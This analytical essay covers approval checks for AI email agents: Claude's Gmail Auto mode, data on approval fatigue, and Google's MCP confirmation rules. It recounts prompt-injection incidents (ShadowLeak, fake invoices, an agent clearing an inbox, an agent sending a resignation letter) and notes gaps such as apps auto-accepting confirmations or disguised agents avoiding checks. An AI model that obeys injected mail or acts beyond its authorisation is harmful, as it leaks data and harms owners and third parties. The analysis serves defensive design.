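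All of this assumes that the owner reads what they approve, but Anthropic's figures for coding suggest that many people don't. Users at first accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97 per cent. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off the requests or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

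The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because Anthropic knew that each tester had seen one dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about permission requests. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Overall, the automatic check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the check had allowed, so requiring both would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone.

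The testers were working in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than someone sending email under their own name. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with habit. If 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, a person who always clicks "yes" is almost always right, and each harmless request makes the next one seem less worth reading.

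### A day with 50 outgoing messages

An owner who sends 50 emails a day, at two minutes each, would spend 100 minutes writing them. If Claude drafts them instead, the owner still has to read each original message and draft, and sometimes look up a fact, to approve the replies properly. If that takes a minute per email on average, approval takes 50 minutes a day, half of the time Claude was supposed to save. The owner also has to be available, so an urgent reply that Claude drafts during a meeting waits until the meeting ends.

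The owner could instead spend five seconds on each draft. That takes about four minutes a day, but it is only enough time to notice a strange recipient or an obviously inappropriate sentence. If the assistant sends emails without approval, the owner saves the full 100 minutes but checks nothing.

Over 250 working days, Claude would send 12,500 messages. If one in 1,000 were seriously wrong, that would be 12 or 13 a year. An owner who caught bad messages at the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands would let about 11 through. A check that stopped 89 per cent, as Auto mode did in the same experiment, would let through one or two. It would also interrupt the owner far less. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, or about one message a week at this owner's volume.

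These rates come from coding, and the dangerous commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous. A subtle disclosure to the wrong client might get past the check much more often. But the calculation explains why Anthropic prefers an automatic check to 50 requests a day, and it shows that the owner has too little attention to divide it evenly among all messages.

### Between drafting and free sending

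The simplest compromise is to let Claude write drafts but block the three sending tools. The owner then reviews the drafts in Gmail two or three times a day and sends the good ones. This takes as long as approving each message, but the owner can choose when to do it and can edit drafts that are nearly right. It suits people whose mail can wait a few hours.

Letting Claude send freely to people the owner has written to before, and only draft messages to everyone else, would save more time. If 35 of the 50 messages go to known recipients, the owner has 15 drafts to read. The rule also keeps a stranger from getting private data by asking for it in a first email. It doesn't protect against an email sent from a known contact's hacked account, or stop Claude from sending a harmful message to a colleague.

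The tool settings that Anthropic describes can only approximate this rule. An owner could allow replies and require approval for new messages and forwards, which would keep Claude from using those two tools to write to an address an attacker chose. But a reply goes to the sender, who may be the attacker.

Because nobody can recall an email once it is sent, delayed sending would have the software hold each message for, say, an hour, during which the owner could cancel it. This only catches mistakes if the owner checks the held messages in time, so the delay has to be longer than the usual gap between checks, which is too long for urgent replies. The method works best for routine mail to people outside the company, where an hour matters little and a mistake could do serious harm.

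Another option is for the user to approve a plan instead of each step. In November 2025, Anthropic added this to its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, which carries out an approved plan within its limits without asking again. There is some evidence that people take plans more seriously than individual requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many of the plans because they wanted the work done differently, not because they saw a danger, but they had at least read them. For email, a plan to "reply to the six urgent messages" would be too vague, since the risk lies in what the replies contain. A plan would be more worth reading if it had one line for each message, naming the recipient and any private information in the reply.

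An owner could combine several of these, for example by letting Claude send acknowledgements to known contacts after a short delay but hold anything with an attachment, a price or a new recipient as a draft. The owner would then read perhaps 10 messages a day instead of 50, and be more likely to read them properly. Google also has a say in which agents may send from its accounts, whatever the owner and Anthropic prefer.

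### Objections and the case for sending

Some of the users TechRadar quoted didn't want Claude in Gmail. One joked that "the hard part is the apology email it sends next". Another feared that Claude would reveal their costs or another client's intellectual property, and pointed out that an apology from Claude would not bring the client back.

Reviewers were less hostile but mostly cautious. In *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail*, written for the technology site BGR, Hawkins (2026) said Claude seemed to handle most tasks well enough. One user had found it signing off with "cheers", a word they never used. Hawkins thought it was a bad idea to leave Claude unsupervised, because nobody would catch its errors before they were sent, and worried that Anthropic might train its models on people's mail. Anthropic says it doesn't train on data from the Gmail connector, but if a user has agreed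 to training on their chats, it may train on answers from Claude that include details from their mail.

Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* suggested testing the feature first, and Engadget advised readers to start with approval on and relax it once they were comfortable with the quality and tone of the replies. A trial like this is a good way to check Claude's tone but a poor way to find rare failures. Summer Yue had tested OpenClaw for weeks before it cleared out her real inbox. An owner who approves 50 messages each workday for four weeks and finds nothing wrong has seen 1,000 good messages, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, Claude would send about 37 bad messages in a year. The owner also learns almost nothing about how Claude handles attacks, because there may not have been one that month.

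The case for letting Claude send email depends on what people would do otherwise. Anthropic made a similar argument about its coding agent, saying that whether a 17 per cent miss rate is acceptable depends on what the check replaces. It is a big improvement for someone who had turned approvals off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who read every request carefully. By the same reasoning, a mailbox owner who clicks "approve" 50 times a day without reading loses little by letting a classifier decide. People who write all their own email also send things to the wrong person.

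Anthropic supports this with data from real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in Auto mode, Claude had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The comparison is suggestive, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Because Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions, the figures don't show how often harm occurs in either mode overall.

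A low failure rate is defensible when the users who choose to accept it also bear the consequences. Someone who mostly confirms appointments can reasonably accept an occasional wrong reply to save an hour a day. But mistakes in email often harm someone else, such as a client whose prices are sent to a competitor, and that client never chose Auto mode. The mailbox owner may not have chosen it either, if they connected Gmail in August, when Claude asked before sending each message, and never changed the settings.

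## Google's rules for AI agents in Gmail

Google runs Gmail and also sells an assistant for it, Gemini. Because Google controls the mailbox, it can refuse a request from any company's assistant, even if an attacker has tricked the model into making it. From February 2027, Google will use this power to control how other companies' agents connect to Gmail, and some developers and users of those agents object.

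### Gemini in the inbox

Google described Gemini's defences against prompt injection in June 2025, the month EchoLeak became public. Classifiers check emails and files for malicious instructions before Gemini uses them. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, and its software surrounds retrieved text with reminders to keep to the user's task. Gemini's answers don't display images from external URLs, and links flagged as suspicious are removed. Users must also confirm certain actions, such as deleting a calendar event, before Gemini takes them.

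The classifiers, training and reminders make attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out, and the training had limited success. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to attack in Gray Swan's contest, though the contest tested the model and not Gmail, so attackers didn't have to get past Google's other defenses. The rule on images is more dependable. Microsoft relied on a list of approved sites and was still fixing image leaks in 2026.

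AI Inbox, a newer Gmail feature, picks out important mail and lists the tasks in it. In *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026) reported on 7 October that Google was working on a way to hand these tasks to Gemini, based on phrases they had found in the Gmail app's code. The user would tap "Start with Gemini" beside a task, and Gemini would ask for input when needed and mark the finished work "Ready for review". They expect Gemini to wait for approval before it sends any email, although none of the phrases they list mentions sending. Google may still change or drop the feature.

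User approval would solve only part of the problem with this design. AI Inbox takes its tasks from the user's mail, so a stranger can create one by sending an email. Another phrase in the code is "Accomplish this Task", apparently the instruction Gemini would receive after the tap. If so, the user would in effect be telling Gemini to deal with whatever the email asks, and CaMeL's fixed plans can't handle that kind of request. Barracuda has found emails written to plant a false priority in an assistant's summary. With this feature, a user who believed the summary could start the attacker's task with one tap.

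Google has announced an always-on agent for companies. Hale (2026) reports in *Google reveals Gemini Agents* that each agent will get its own Gmail account. A separate account helps with safety because colleagues can tell the agent's messages from its user's. A company could also forward the agent only the mail it needs instead of giving it access to an employee's whole mailbox.

### Workspace Studio

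Customers can already automate email in Workspace Studio, where users can build "flows", or series of steps, without programming skills. At first, a flow could draft an email but not send it. On 17 August 2026, Google announced in *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* that flows could now act as well as draft, and introduced controls to accompany the change.

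Administrators can require the user's approval before a flow shares data outside the company, including by email. They can also turn off specific types of steps or block webhooks, which pass data from a flow to another web service. Blocking webhooks matters because requiring approval for emails does little to prevent leaks if a flow can contact an outside server directly, as Deep Research did in ShadowLeak.

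A new flow runs with only the permissions its steps need, rather than all of its owner's permissions. An administrator can suspend all flows at once or remove a single permission from one of them. Summer Yue had no comparable way to stop OpenClaw from her phone, but Google gives these controls to an administrator, who may not be the person whose mail is disappearing.

Another setting, on by default but still in testing, attributes a flow's actions to the flow and shows who owns the flow. The audit log also records which flow sent an email. In a fraud like October's fake invoices, accounts payable would see that a flow had forwarded the invoice, and an investigator would have a reason to look beyond the controller. The approval rule for outside recipients would not apply, because the invoice would stay inside the company.

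Some editions of Workspace add data loss prevention for flows. It can block a flow or make the user review it, depending on the source data, the data the flow uses and who could see the result. As with FIDES, its decisions depend partly on where data came from, but an administrator has to choose the conditions. For now, the narrower permissions, attribution and extra log entries apply only to newly created flows, so a company's older flows have weaker controls.

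### What an outside app has to pass

Assistants from companies other than Google need the mailbox owner to grant them OAuth scopes. Google classes a Gmail scope as restricted if it lets an app read, create or change messages, or control forwarding or access to the mailbox. Any useful email assistant needs at least one of these restricted scopes.

Google's developer policy allows access to Gmail for four purposes: email programs in which people read and write their mail, automatic backup, productivity tools, and services that report on mail for the user's benefit, such as flight trackers. Its examples of productivity tools include delayed sending, mail merge and AI summaries, but not an agent that decides for itself what to send. A developer could still reasonably present such an agent as a productivity tool.

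Google allows developers to request only the permissions their current features need and tells them not to request more for features they might add later. This is a good rule, but it can't work fully because Gmail's scopes are too broad. Even an assistant that only writes drafts has to request permission to send email.

Apps with restricted scopes must also follow the Cloud Application Security Assessment, a set of security checks. Google may require regular reviews by an outside assessor it designates, depending on which interface an app uses and how many users it has. Developers have to encrypt the mail they store and report suspected breaches to Google before saying anything publicly. They must not use the data for advertising or to train general AI models.

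The policy also requires developers to protect against prompt injection, using either Google's screening service, Model Armor, or an alternative. According to Google's *Configure MCP security*, developers must screen both prompts and responses, and those who use their own tool must document it so that users can accept the risk. Neither document sets a minimum detection rate, so a developer could apparently comply with a detector as weak as the text classifiers in the LLMail-Inject contest. Model Armor also poses a privacy risk because, with logging on, it records everything it screens, which for an email assistant includes private mail.

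### One permission for everything that follows

This kind of review suits an app whose code determines what it does. A mail-merge app, for example, sends a message the user wrote to a list the user chose. An assessor can work out before release when the app will send mail and to whom, and a user who grants permission once has a fair idea of what the app will do.

With an agent, the same permission covers every tool call the model makes later, and those calls depend partly on emails that haven't arrived yet. An assessor can check that the developer encrypts stored mail, but neither the assessor nor the mailbox owner who clicks "Allow" can know what the agent will send next month.

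Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the company's older interfaces and its new tools for agents. It describes traditional REST APIs, which ordinary software uses to reach Gmail, as designed for "deterministic app calls". The new tools still use OAuth for sign-in and permissions, but they add checks when the agent acts.

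### The change of 24 November 2026

Google released a preview of an MCP server for Gmail on 22 April 2026, according to its *Gmail API release notes*. Agents could use it to read mail, create drafts and apply labels. On 24 November, Google made the server generally available, along with seven others for services such as Drive and Calendar, and published new terms called the Workspace AI Tools Addendum.

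Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, quotes Google's main rule, under which software that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" must connect through "a Google MCP" from 1 February 2027. Smith thinks the definition plausibly covers even a personal script that passes an inbox to a language model. Ordinary software, such as a nightly backup, can keep using the REST API. The quoted clause mentions only MCP, but Google's announcement presents its new command-line tool, the Workspace CLI, as a second managed way to connect agents. The CLI suits agents that run commands on the user's own computer, as OpenClaw does.

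The terms also forbid developers to disguise an agent. Google can cut off a tool that breaks either rule or suspend the developer's account. It relies first on developers to identify their own agents by ticking a box when they register an app. It will also depend partly on spotting agents by their behaviour. An agent that calls the REST API directly after 1 February will still work, though only up to the standard usage limits, so a disguised agent could send mail without passing through the new checks until Google caught it.

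Google manages the servers, so it can improve a tool for every agent at once. An agent that looks up the available tools each time it runs will get new ones automatically. This could weaken a safeguard like Considus's, which depends on the assistant not having a tool for sending email. If Google adds one to the server, a draft-only assistant might get it without its developer choosing to add it, unless the developer filters the list or the new tool needs a permission the mailbox owner hasn't granted.

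Google also says its MCP tools return summaries produced inside Workspace instead of raw data, which makes requests cheaper. The agent would then see less text written by strangers. But a summary can still contain a false claim, and the agent would have less of the original message to check it against.

### How long an assistant may remember

The addendum allows developers to process Workspace data only for active tasks the user has authorised, and they must delete the data when the user disconnects. Google can also impose a 30-day limit on material derived from the data, including search indexes, user profiles and an assistant's memory. Smith expects this limit to affect products most. An assistant that keeps an index of old mail to answer questions about last year's contracts would have to rebuild the index every month or give it up.

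A shorter memory reduces what a thief could steal from the assistant's developer. It might also remove planted text, such as the note that ERNW's researchers got Shortwave to save in its long-term memory, if Google's definition covers such notes. Even then, the note could influence the assistant for a month. The limit would not remove the original malicious email from the mailbox, so a rebuilt index would include it again.

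### How Google's servers ask for approval

The servers require the user's confirmation before an agent sends email, changes who can see a Drive file or makes bulk edits, according to Google's description as reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. They also keep audit logs and let administrators control agents' access. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presents the servers alongside Agent Gateway, a Google Cloud product that applies common security controls to a company's agents.

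Google's developer guides call the method for handling approvals "form elicitation". Elicitation is a feature of the Model Context Protocol that lets a server ask the user for something in the middle of a request. Suppose an assistant has written a reply to Dave, the customer who wants to know when his order will arrive:

1. The model writes a tool call to send the reply.
2. Google's server holds the request and asks the assistant's app for the user's approval.
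3. The app shows the question, and the user accepts or declines.
4. The app passes the answer to the server, which sends the email or refuses.

The confirmation doesn't depend on the model's context. The server would still require it if compaction had removed the owner's instruction to ask first, or if an injected email had caused the model to act as if the owner had already agreed.

Step 3 is the weak point because another company's app asks the user the question. The Model Context Protocol (2025) leaves the design of the screen to the app, but requires the app to make clear which server sent the question, offer ways to decline and cancel, and let users review their answers before sending them. Google's server receives the answer from the app and can't verify that a person gave it. A developer could write an app that always accepts, perhaps because the user once chose not to be asked again.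 Such an app would probably break Google's policy, which tells developers to have users confirm individual tool calls, but Google couldn't detect this from the exchange.

The protocol also has a mode for sensitive matters such as passwords, in which the app sends the user to a web page. Google could use this mode to show the recipient and the full message on its own page, where the app couldn't answer for the user. The extra page would be tiresome for someone who sends 50 messages a day, so Google might reserve it for new recipients or attachments.

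A strict confirmation requirement would also conflict with Claude's Auto mode, which normally sends mail without the user's confirmation. If Google enforces its rule for every company, Auto mode will have to get confirmation before sending each Gmail message. If Google makes an exception for Anthropic, the rule won't protect users of one of the best-known assistants, who will have to rely on Anthropic's automatic check.

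### Who may send

When Smith examined the Gmail server on 26 November, two days after its release, most developers couldn't use it to send mail. They could use it to search and read mail, create drafts, apply labels and move messages to the trash or spam. Tools to send, reply to and forward mail and to edit drafts existed, but a Google page on usage limits described them as open only to partners. Google hadn't said how a company could become a partner.

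The assistant had no tool for editing drafts, so if the owner asked for changes, it had to write a second draft and leave the first in the mailbox. This created a small risk that the owner would later send the wrong version.

The situation seems to have changed almost immediately. On 27 November, *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that Gmail's server was adding tools for sending, replying, forwarding and four other mailbox operations. A documented tool may not be available to every developer, and Parekh wrote on 1 December that Google was still working to close the gap between the old interfaces and the new servers. A developer planning an assistant that sends mail should therefore test the tools with an ordinary account before relying on them.

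If sending remained limited to partners, independent developers' assistants could only draft emails after 1 February, because using the REST API to send them would breach the terms. Their users would be safer from unwanted messages but would lose the sending feature, without having chosen either change.

### Trying the confirmation on earlier cases

A mail provider is in a good position to stop a deceived model from sending mail, but this check covers only some of the ways an assistant can do harm.

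| Earlier case | Would the server's confirmation have helped? |
|---|---|
| An agent forwards the fake invoice of October 2026 | Only if the controller declines a request that looks like normal work |
| ChatGPT Atlas sends a resignation letter | No, because a browser agent uses the mail site as its user would and doesn't call Google's server |
| Deep Research leaks an employee's details in ShadowLeak | No, because the details left in a web request, not an email |
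| OpenClaw clears out Yue's inbox | Only if Google treats the deletions as a bulk edit |

The invoice case depends on a controller who may approve routine requests out of habit. Showing that the instruction came from a stranger's email would help more than another plain "Send this message?" prompt, because it would give the controller a reason to check the request.

Whether Google's confirmation rule would apply in Yue's case depends on what Google counts as a bulk edit. An agent can move 200 messages to the trash in one request or in 200 separate ones. If only the single request counts, an agent that trashes messages one at a time would never trigger the confirmation. An hourly limit on total deletions would cover both methods.

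ShadowLeak shows why controlling access to the mailbox isn't enough to protect its contents. Google can see that an authorised assistant has read a message, but it can't see where the text goes after reaching another company's servers. Only the assistant's developer can stop the text from being sent on from there, for example by restricting web access, as OpenAI does in Lockdown Mode.

The usage limits have a similar gap. When Google previewed the new model in May, it said the model was meant to protect against abuse of its interfaces and "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning large amounts of data leaving by accident. A limit can slow down an app that copies thousands of mailboxes, but it offers little protection to one person with a valuable secret, because an agent needs only a single request to read an email containing a login code or an acquisition plan.

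### Who benefits from the rules

The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported a backlash from business customers and developers. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said his firm might have to leave Gmail because it builds its own agents for jobs such as forwarding travel receipts. Joshua McKenty, who runs the security company Polyguard, uses one company's agent to find urgent messages and Claude to draft his replies. He fears that Google's own agents will get privileges that other agents don't.

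Google told The Information that it made the change to safeguard users' data and to protect its infrastructure from "automated misuse". It said its own agents, including the Gemini agent for companies, follow the same rules.

Peter Liu, a co-founder of Compound, which makes agents for financial services, believes Google wants everyone to use MCP so that it can constrain what agents do. That description is fair, and constraining agents is also the security argument for the change. If a model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's, someone outside the model has to constrain it, and the mail provider can do this for many assistants at once.

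The addendum also bans developers from using Workspace data to build a product that competes with Workspace, a rule that protects Google's business more than anyone's mailbox. Google opened the sending tools to partners first, which may have been a cautious way to test them, but it published no criteria for this early access, so rivals couldn't tell whether it was being cautious or favouring its partners. Outsiders also can't easily check whether Gemini, which Google builds into Gmail, faces the same limits as third-party assistants.

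The fees are a weaker objection, at least for small developers. From 1 April 2027, Google will charge large-scale users between $0.10 and $0.50 per 1,000 requests, depending on the type of request. A project can make up to 5,000 MCP requests a day per Workspace app for free, and Google expects more than 99 per cent of active agent developers to stay below that limit. If an assistant makes 100 Gmail requests a day for each user, the free allowance covers 50 users. A developer who exceeds the limit pays for every request, including the first 5,000, or between $0.30 and $1.50 per user for a 30-day month before any volume discount. A company that charges for its assistant could probably cover this, but the developer of a free assistant with a million users would owe at least $300,000 a month at list prices.

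Google could keep the confirmation and still answer much of the criticism by publishing the conditions for access to every tool, applying them to Gemini, and letting administrators compare the audit logs of Google's agents with those of its competitors' agents. If companies like Appenzeller's switch to a mail provider that lets agents connect freely, they will avoid Google's restrictions but have to build their own check on what those agents send.
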